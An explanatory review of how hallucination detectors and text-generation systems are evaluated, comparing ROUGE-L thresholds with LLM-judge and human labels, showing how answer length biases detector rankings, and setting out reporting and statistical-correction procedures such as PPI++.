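*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of these, 28% took labels from overlap metrics and 39% from LLM judges. Only 14 of the 61 papers with automatic labels had checked them against human judgments. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists four detector papers that used ROUGE-L, one with a threshold of 0.3 and three with 0.5.

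### What length does to the label

If an answer of n words contains the whole gold answer of g words in the right order, its ROUGE-L is 2g / (n + g), the same as token F1 on LoCoMo. This is at least 0.3 only if n is at most about 5.7 times g, so a correct answer can reach 0.3 with no more than five words if the gold answer has one word, and no more than 11 if it has two. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that most gold answers in the usual datasets have only one or two words.

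*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of ROUGE-L mislabelling an answer. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the model replies with a 12-word sentence that names Jane Austen and gives 1813 as the year of publication. The gold answer is "1813", but the reply's ROUGE-L is 0.15, so it counts as a hallucination. For another question, the model answers "23 episodes" when the gold answer is "24 episodes", which scores 0.50 and counts as correct.

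Such errors favour any detector whose score rises with answer length. For example, a model might answer 100 questions that have one-word gold answers, getting 50 right and 50 wrong. In each group, half the answers have three words and half have 15. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so its AUROC as a detector is 0.50. Under ROUGE-L, the 25 short correct answers score 0.50 and are labelled correct, but the 25 long correct ones score 0.125 and are labelled wrong. The wrong answers are also labelled wrong if they share no words with the gold answers. Every answer labelled correct is then short, while 50 of the 75 labelled wrong are long, so the AUROC of length rises to 50/75 + ½ · 25/75, or 0.83.

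Janiak and colleagues tested the effect by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. After four repetitions, AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on one dataset and from 0.84 to 0.92 on another. They do not name the detector that produced these figures.

### The check against people

Janiak and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google queries), TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labelled each answer twice, once by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once with a GPT-4o-mini judge that saw the gold answer. Three people then graded 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that people considered wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method flagged.

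| Label | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

The figures are consistent with a sample of 70 wrong answers and 130 correct ones, with agreement measured by Cohen's κ. Each method caught 67 of the wrong answers, but ROUGE-L also flagged 100 of the correct ones, while the judge flagged 24. The paper's text at one point describes ROUGE as having high precision, which contradicts its table.

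The researchers chose this sample to include cases where the two labels conflict, so these rates do not describe ordinary data. On the full datasets, ROUGE-L agrees with the judge much better. Without a threshold, its score separates the answers the judge accepted from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, higher than BERTScore, BLEU or either of the two factual-consistency metrics in the same comparison. Much of the mislabelling therefore comes from using a threshold to convert a fairly informative score into a label.

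The labelling method can change which model looks more accurate. With five worked examples in the prompt, ROUGE-L marks 28.1% of Llama's NQ-Open answers and 20.9% of Mistral's as correct. The judge marks 29.2% of Llama's and 35.8% of Mistral's as correct.

### How the detectors' scores move

The next table gives AUROC on NQ-Open without examples in the prompt. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's words are under the model. Length-normalised entropy measures uncertainty over several sampled answers, adjusted for their length. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet measure variation in the model's internal activations.

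| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.605 |
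| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.511 | 0.515 |

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for Perplexity with Mistral, calculated by dividing the change by the lower, judge-based score. Dividing by the ROUGE-based score instead gives a drop of 31.5%.

ROUGE-L labels do not inflate every detector's score. With Llama, several detectors score about the same or higher when judge labels replace ROUGE-L labels. Perplexity's score falls by 0.009 on NQ-Open but rises by 0.056 on TriviaQA, where semantic entropy's score rises by 0.063. Length-normalised entropy scores higher with judge labels on all three datasets.

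The ranking changes more consistently. Among these seven detectors, answer length ranks first for both models with ROUGE-L labels and fifth with judge labels. Semantic entropy ranks first with judge labels, but fifth for Mistral and fourth for Llama with ROUGE-L labels. Across all detectors and datasets, the two sets of AUROC scores for Mistral have a Pearson correlation of 0.55, so one set accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other.

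eRank shows how the label can decide a paper's conclusion. Janiak and colleagues adapted it as a new hallucination detector, and with ROUGE-L labels it beats every other detector in the table except answer length. After seeing the judge-based scores, they reported it as a negative result.

eRank and EigenScore also follow length closely, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Perplexity is harder to explain, because with Mistral it falls as answers get longer (r = −0.42). None of the paper's detector scores is below 0.50, so the researchers may have scored each detector in whichever direction worked better. In that case, low perplexity could have marked long answers as hallucinations.

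Worked examples in the prompt shrink the gap between ROUGE-L and judge results for most detectors, probably because they lead the model to answer in the short style of the gold answers. Without examples, the average score for semantic entropy with Mistral across the datasets falls from 0.782 to 0.712 when the judge replaces ROUGE-L. With examples, it falls only from 0.750 to 0.732, but the score for answer length still falls from 0.865 to 0.693.

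Length still has some value as a signal, since its AUROC stays above 0.60 with judge labels. Wrong answers tend to be longer in these data. In *U-Space* (2026), which covers harder reasoning questions as well as trivia, length alone reached 0.686, almost the same as a supervised detector's 0.688.

### Errors that the label and the detector share

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out when wrong labels distort a comparison of detectors. Let A be a detector's true AUROC, a the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, their result simplifies to

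measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) · (A − 0.5)

If labelling errors are unrelated to a detector's scores, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.59 with ROUGE-L labels (a = 0.91, b = 0.40 in the human check above) and 0.71 with the judge's (a = 0.97, b = 0.74). Such errors pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.50 but, with enough data, don't change the ranking as long as a + b exceeds 1. Mistral's detectors scored higher with the less accurate labels, so their scores must be related to the labelling errors.

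Length creates such a relation because it affects both the uncertainty measure and the ROUGE-L label. One common uncertainty measure is the probability of the whole answer, the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 30-token answer has 0.04, so the longer one looks much less certain. ROUGE-L is also more likely to label the longer answer as wrong, and when that label is mistaken, the detector is still counted as right for flagging the answer.

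Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures using seven labelling methods, on four models and four datasets. Simple length baselines were competitive when ROUGE-L's F-score or BERTScore supplied the labels, but ranked last when LLM-based judges did. Four people graded each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B. A Qwen2.5-72B judge and AlignScore, a small model trained to check factual consistency, agreed best with the human grades and depended least on length.

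ROUGE-L recall came next, with a threshold requiring the whole gold answer to appear in order. Recall doesn't penalise long answers, but a model could exploit this by listing several guesses. The ordinary ROUGE-L F-score agreed much less with human judgments, and its best threshold differed between datasets.

As on REALSumm, the graders worked from the reference and had to decide, without using their own knowledge, whether an answer was equivalent to the gold answer. The study therefore supports using the judge to test equivalence, but provides less evidence about whether the judge can recognise a true answer that the reference lacks.

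Even when a judge replaces ROUGE-L, the labels and the uncertainty scores can be wrong on the same answers if one language model supplies both. LLM judges can also favour long answers, and a judge that accepted too many long wrong answers would make length look like a worse detector than it is. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) avoids most of the problem by using questions with a numeric answer or an option letter, which a program can match exactly. Length can still matter with these questions if long answers more often fail to name an option the program recognises.

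### A lower threshold or a different judge

If long answers fail at 0.3, researchers could lower the threshold. On 100 TriviaQA answers by Llama 3.1 8B, Ilia and Aziz found that ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 labelled answers about as well as their LLM judges, while a threshold of 0.3 was only moderately good. Valjakka and colleagues had a person check 900 answers by three models for false statements, and found that the best ROUGE-L thresholds were even lower, between 0.03 and 0.07.

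At a threshold of 0.03, one matching word is enough to pass an answer of up to 65 words, so many wrong answers pass too. ROUGE-L then goes from mostly flagging correct answers to mostly missing hallucinations. For Mistral's answers, it missed 83 hallucinations and flagged only six correct answers.

In the same study, the judge's agreement with human labels depended heavily on its instructions. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim the reference contradicts or does not support. Another limited it to claims that contradict the reference or themselves, or are false in a specific detail. The table gives Cohen's κ with the human labels.

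| Label | Llama 3 8B answers | Gemma 2 9B answers | Mistral 7B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, best threshold for each model | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, "not supported" prompt | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4, "contradicted or false" prompt | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, "not supported" prompt | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, "contradicted or false" prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

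With the "not supported" prompt, GPT-5.4 did worse than ROUGE-L, flagging 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers. Under a literal reading of that prompt, the sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* is a hallucination because the gold answer, "1813", doesn't mention Jane Austen. A judge that follows the prompt wrongly penalises true additions, as ROUGE-L does, and long answers contain more of them. When the researchers removed such additions from a set of answers, a judge using the prompt flagged 23% of the correct ones, down from 53%.

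Labelling also needs a rule for refusals. Janiak and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination, while *CHORD* (2026), a detector paper that uses a judge because ROUGE-L labels are noisy, does not. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, so the choice of rule would change about a fifth of the labels.

Judges become less reliable on longer answers, even with the better prompt. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, the three judges that agreed best with the human labels differed from them on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Some of these differences may be human mistakes, since longer answers contain more claims to check.

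Labels that agree well with people on individual answers can still lead to a wrong ranking of detectors. Ilia and Aziz found that detector rankings could differ considerably between labels of similar quality, and that the best detectors' scores often fell the most. On Llama 3.1 8B's TriviaQA answers, asking the model how confident it was gave an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels, but averaged 0.81 even with the automatic labels that agreed well with people. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the AUROC of the worst of seven detectors rose from 0.67 to about 0.96 with the poorest labels, and it usually ranked first.

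Researchers can therefore pick a label that favours their preferred method. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a detector could gain from being scored with the most favourable label on each dataset instead of an average over several LLM judges. Perplexity's share of top-three finishes rose from 12.5% to 44%, and answer length's rose from 31% to 56%.

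## How to report both scores in one paper

Authors who report both ROUGE-L and a judge's score can emphasize whichever looks better. Stating in advance which score is the main one leaves them much less room to do this.

### Current practice

Yang and colleagues examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics. Fewer than 1% used LLM judges before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, when judges became more common than human evaluation (43%). Only 16% of the 2025 papers, about a third of those that used a judge, compared it with human graders.

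To get these figures, Yang and colleagues had three open models answer four yes-or-no questions about each of the conferences' 14,171 papers, such as whether the paper used an LLM as a judge. They took the majority answer and had a fourth model check it against the paper. They then kept only papers on the 30 most common tasks with open-ended output. The models' answers matched human annotations of 110 papers 95% of the time on LLM judges and 90% on human evaluation, but only 75% on automatic metrics. Most of the errors came from papers that were not about text generation, and the task filter removed many of those.

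Yang and colleagues call researchers' reluctance to give up overlap metrics "metric inertia". The share of translation papers using BLEU fell from 89% in 2020 to 62% in 2025, but it is still the most common metric there. They suggest that one cause is that many datasets come with a single reference, which makes an overlap score quick to compute. Their counts merge BLEU-1 with BLEU and ROUGE-L with the other ROUGE variants, so we can't tell from them how common either score is.

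Authors also rarely say what quality a metric is meant to measure. In a sample of 50 papers with 183 mentions of metrics, two annotators agreed that the authors had named the quality in only 21% of cases. The share was 12% for BLEU and 11% for ROUGE. Authors who did name a quality chose different ones for the same metric, such as coherence for BLEU in one paper and relevance in another. Unless authors say what ROUGE-L is meant to measure, readers can't tell whether it should agree with a judge's grade for coherence.

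The evidence on LLM judges comes from results extracted by hand from 70 papers. The judges' median correlation with human graders was moderately high for overall quality, but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. Typical correlations could be even lower, because authors may be more likely to publish a validation that went well. Another 179 papers had both judge scores and human ratings but did not compare them. In three quarters of these, the judges and humans shared at least one criterion, so the papers could have reported the agreement without collecting more data.

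In their checklist, Yang and colleagues recommend that authors treat overlap scores on open-ended tasks as secondary, and add or substitute a metric that compares meaning. Authors should also state which quality each metric measures and validate the judge against people on each criterion. Where the judge agrees poorly with people, experts should do the grading. A metric that compares meaning won't help everywhere. On German law exams, BERTScore followed the judge's grades less closely than ROUGE did.

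### Settings that change a score

The same outputs can get different ROUGE scores from different software. *CiteBench* (2022) reports that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about three points out of 100 when the files2rouge package replaced Hugging Face's. The main cause was that only one of the packages stems words by default, which means cutting them down so that "approved" matches "approves". Three points is more than many new methods gain. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce published ROUGE scores in which only one result came within 0.5 points, even though some of the models were public.

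In the common rouge-score package, ROUGE-Lsum is Lin's sentence-by-sentence method, and plain ROUGE-L treats the whole text as one sentence. Suppose the reference is "Rents rose in March. Wages fell that spring." and the output has the same sentences in reverse order. ROUGE-L is 0.50, because only one of the two sentences can match in order. ROUGE-Lsum is 1.00 if the sentences are separated by line breaks and 0.50 if they aren't, because the package uses line breaks to find sentences.

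The unreported setting that changes BLEU most is usually tokenisation, the way software splits text into words and punctuation. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored one system's translations with several common configurations, and the results differed by about one point on average and by up to 1.8. Using two references instead of one raised the system's English–Finnish score from 22.0 to 25.3. Post's remedy is sacreBLEU, a program that does its own tokenisation and prints a line recording the settings, which authors can copy into their paper.

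BLEU-1 is less sensitive to tokenisation than the usual BLEU because it doesn't need runs of words to match. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, which are written labels for signs and often end in an asterisk. Splitting off the asterisks lets them match each other, which raises BLEU from 10.2 to 25.6 but raises BLEU-1, worked out from the same figures, only from 37 to 40. Tokenisation can change scores for single outputs even more. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020) gives a case where tokenisation alone changes one output's score by more than 15 points with one version of BLEU and nearly 40 with another. The versions differ partly in smoothing, which BLEU-1 hardly needs because one matching word keeps it above zero.

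A system's BLEU-1 score also depends on whether it is averaged over answers or computed from their pooled words. Suppose a system writes a 10-word answer with 8 matching words and a 90-word answer with 27, each as long as its reference. Their BLEU-1 scores are 0.80 and 0.30, which average 0.55. Corpus BLEU-1 pools the words first and gives 35/100, or 0.35. Pooling also lets an answer longer than its reference make up for one that is too short, because the brevity penalty applies only to the total length.

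LLM judges have no standard settings either. On LoCoMo, changing only the prompt moved the memory system Nemori's score from 0.60 to 0.78. Changing the judge model can matter as much. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, ran two judges on answers that Chatbot Arena users had compared. When users preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 74% of the time and the newer GPT-5.2 only 47%. When users preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude, GPT-4o-mini agreed 50% of the time and GPT-5.2 64%. Each figure is uncertain because it comes from only about two dozen pairs, but the results are reason not to assume that a newer judge is better on every comparison. The scale also matters, because a gain of 0.5 is an eighth of a 1-to-5 scale but only a two-hundredth of a 0-to-100 scale.

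### A reporting procedure

A paper that uses both scores can avoid most of these problems in five steps.

1. Name the main measure before the results, and say what quality it measures. The main measure might be a judge's grade for factual accuracy, with ROUGE-L as a secondary measure of how much of the reference's wording an answer repeats. The authors then can't switch to the other score when the main one disappoints.
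2. Give the settings. For an overlap score, these are the exact variant, the package and its version, stemming, tokenisation, sentence splitting, the number and origin of the references, and the way of averaging. For a judge, they are the model version, the date, the full prompt, the scale, and whether the judge saw a reference. If a model shortened the answers before scoring, as in some work on agent memory, its prompt belongs here too.
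3. Report the correlation between the overlap score and the judge, both for individual outputs and for system averages, with intervals. The two correlations can even have opposite signs.
4. Report each system's average output length and how closely each score follows length. BLEU ranked the systems on the German law exams almost exactly by word count, which readers could discover only because the paper listed the word counts.
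5. Have people read a sample of the outputs on which the scores disagree, and a random sample as well. The readers should not know which system wrote an output or how it scored. The disagreements show which score is the better guide when they conflict. Only the random sample can reveal errors that both scores make, or show how common each kind of error is.

Simple baselines help readers judge the size of a score, as repeating the question did on ELI5, but a weak baseline can make a system look better than it is. On Klexikon, a German dataset, copying the first three sentences scored 12 to 13 ROUGE-1 points below other equally simple methods.

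For step 3, an approximate 95% interval for a Pearson correlation r over n outputs comes from

artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

with both ends converted back by the function tanh. A correlation of 0.40 over 200 outputs has an interval from 0.28 to 0.51. A correlation of 0.80 over six systems has one from −0.03 to 0.98, so it doesn't even establish that the two scores are related. The formula assumes that the outputs are independent. If several systems answered the same prompts, it is better to draw prompts at random many times, keep all the answers to each prompt together, and see how much the correlation varies.

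For step 5, 100 disagreements are often enough. If the two scores rank 100 pairs of answers differently and people agree with the judge on 70 of them, people would probably agree with the judge in 60% to 78% of all such disagreements.

### Describing the results

The table below uses invented data to show three possible outcomes of comparing a new method with a baseline. Readers chose between the two methods' answers to 100 random prompts, and the changes in ROUGE-L and in the judge's score are too large to be due to chance.

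| Outcome | ROUGE-L | Judge (1–10) | Average words | Readers preferring the new method | Fair description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.21 | 6.4 | 240 | – | – |
| Both rise | 0.24 | 6.9 | 245 | 64 of 100 | "The judge and our readers found the answers better. They also share more words with the references." |
| Only the judge rises | 0.21 | 6.9 | 384 | 51 of 100 | "The judge graded the answers higher, but they were 60% longer and readers had no clear preference." |
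| Only ROUGE-L rises | 0.24 | 6.4 | 238 | 48 of 100 | "The answers are closer to the references in wording. We found no evidence that they are better." |

When both scores rise, the claim that the answers improved depends on the readers' preferences. Their 64% has a margin of error of about nine points, so it is clearly above half. When only the judge's score rises, the authors should first check whether the answers got longer, but the gain may be real. If the answers had stayed the same length and 64 readers had preferred them, the authors could claim an improvement and explain the flat ROUGE-L by showing good answers worded differently from the references. When only ROUGE-L rises, the outputs may have moved closer to the house style of the references, as happened with clinical notes when the prompt included an example from the same dataset. The authors should still read some of the new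 answers, because they may contain facts that the judge missed.

Without human readers, a rise in both scores is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, especially if the judge reads the same reference as ROUGE-L. Suppose each score rises in 70% of comparisons where the new method is better and in 30% of those where it isn't. A rise in ROUGE-L then multiplies the odds that the method is better by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If the judge's errors are unrelated to ROUGE-L's, a rise in the judge's score multiplies the odds by 2.3 again, for a total of about 5.4.

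If ROUGE-L and the judge use the same reference, an answer that merely resembles it can raise both scores. For example, when ROUGE-L has risen, the judge's score might also rise in 80% of the cases where the method is better and in 60% of those where it isn't. The judge's score then multiplies the odds that the method is better by only 0.8/0.6, for a total of 3.1, which is not much more than ROUGE-L provides alone. Taking the reference away from the judge would make the two scores more independent, but judges accept many more wrong answers without one. It is better to give the judge a reference by a different writer, if the budget allows.

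### Correcting a judge with human labels

The alternative annotator test measures whether a judge can replace a human grader. Correction methods use a small set of human labels to remove the effect of the judge's mistakes on the average score. They are easiest to explain for a judge that marks each answer correct or wrong.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such a judge by two rates. Its sensitivity q₁ is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a share θ of all answers is correct, the judge accepts on average

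p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which dates from 1978 and originally corrected for errors in medical screening tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Prediction-powered inference takes the human labels as its starting point and uses the judge to refine them. In the version called PPI++, the estimate is

θ = h + λ(p − p′)

Here h is the share of labelled answers that people accepted, p′ is the share of those answers that the judge accepted, and p is the share of unlabelled answers that the judge accepted. The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. The original method, PPI, fixes λ at 1, and setting λ to 0 would leave out the judge's verdicts.

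Suppose a system writes 1,200 answers and people label a random 200 of them. They accept 120, so h is 0.60. The judge accepts 108 of those 120 and 24 of the 80 that people rejected, which gives q₁ = 0.90, q₀ = 0.70 and p′ = 0.66. It accepts 690 of the 1,000 unlabelled answers, so p is 0.69. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.39/0.60 = 0.65. The best λ for these data is about 0.53, so the PPI++ estimate is 0.60 + 0.53 · (0.69 − 0.66) = 0.616.

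| Estimate | Share correct | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's uncorrected rate | 69.0% | ±2.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 65.0% | ±10 points |
| PPI | 63.0% | ±6.5 points |
| PPI++ | 61.6% | ±5.6 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 60.0% | ±6.8 points |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin of error but is the most misleading. Its margin accounts only for random variation in which answers were sampled, not for the judge's bias, which was six points on the labelled answers. Judging more answers would shrink the margin further without reducing that bias.

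Rogan–Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge, because dividing by 0.60 magnifies every uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when the method beats using human labels alone. A judge that is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time, and even then the method helps only when about half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

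PPI++ works better than Rogan–Gladen with a weak judge because it gives that judge little weight. Chen, Lu and colleagues tried both methods on Claude Opus 4's win rates against three other models, with 41 to 49 human labels for each. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the usual formula, the human labels alone would give intervals 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so adding the judges did not narrow them. The judges matched the users' choices only about 57% to 73% of the time.

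How much a judge narrows the confidence interval depends on its correlation r with the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues' variance formula implies that, with many unlabelled outputs, PPI++ multiplies the interval's width by √(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.3 narrows the interval by 5%. A correlation of 0.6 narrows it by 20%, so 200 labels give the same width as about 313 would without the judge. The formula also applies to scores that don't come from an LLM, so authors could use ROUGE-L in the same way. For a judge that grades from 1 to 5, Chen, Lu and colleagues estimate the average human score for each grade and apply those averages to the unlabelled outputs.

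The two methods also need different labelled answers. PPI++ needs labels for a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. Rogan–Gladen can reuse labels from an older test in which more or fewer of the answers were correct, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that using the same error rates for two models can badly distort the comparison between them. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

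Youden's J, the denominator q₀ + q₁ − 1 in the Rogan–Gladen formula, was the warning sign. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler advises authors to report q₀, q₁ and J with intervals for every model they compare, and to weaken their claims when J is low or differs between models. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that overall accuracy is no substitute for these figures. If 90% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts 95% of all answers at random has 86% accuracy but a J of zero.

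*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another correction, which fits the human and judge labels together by constrained maximum likelihood. All these methods correct a judge only towards the human labels, so if the people who supplied those labels worked from a one-sided reference, the corrected score will be one-sided too.

### Keeping or dropping the overlap score

*References Matter* explains that overlap metrics have lasted because they are simple, need little computing power, adapt easily to other languages and give reproducible results. Reproducibility matters more now that judges are commercial models. A company can withdraw or change a judge within months, but anyone with the same texts and settings can still compute the same ROUGE-L in ten years. Overlap scores also let readers compare results with work that predates LLM judges, and a sudden drop can reveal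 a fault such as truncated outputs.

Comparison with old results is the weakest of these arguments in practice, because few papers record their settings. Post's version line solves the problem for future BLEU scores but can't recover the settings of past ones. The safest way to compare with an older system is to get its outputs and score them again.

The argument for dropping ROUGE is that a score with no known relation to quality misleads readers more than it informs them. Reiter (2022), in *why is rouge so popular*, knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts a summary's real-world usefulness, and mentioned a student project in which it predicted usefulness poorly. ROUGE-L also often fails the easier test of agreeing with human grades. Reporting it beside a judge's score can also lead readers to count one improvement twice.

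Yang and colleagues take a middle position that varies by task. They would keep BLEU in translation only for comparison with earlier work, and ROUGE in summarisation as a measure of coverage. They advise against using either as main evidence in dialogue. This fits the evidence on when references determine what a good answer contains. For tasks where references don't determine this, such as stories and open conversation, authors can leave the overlap score out of the main table and publish the outputs and any references, so that readers can compute ROUGE-L or BLEU-1 if they need it.
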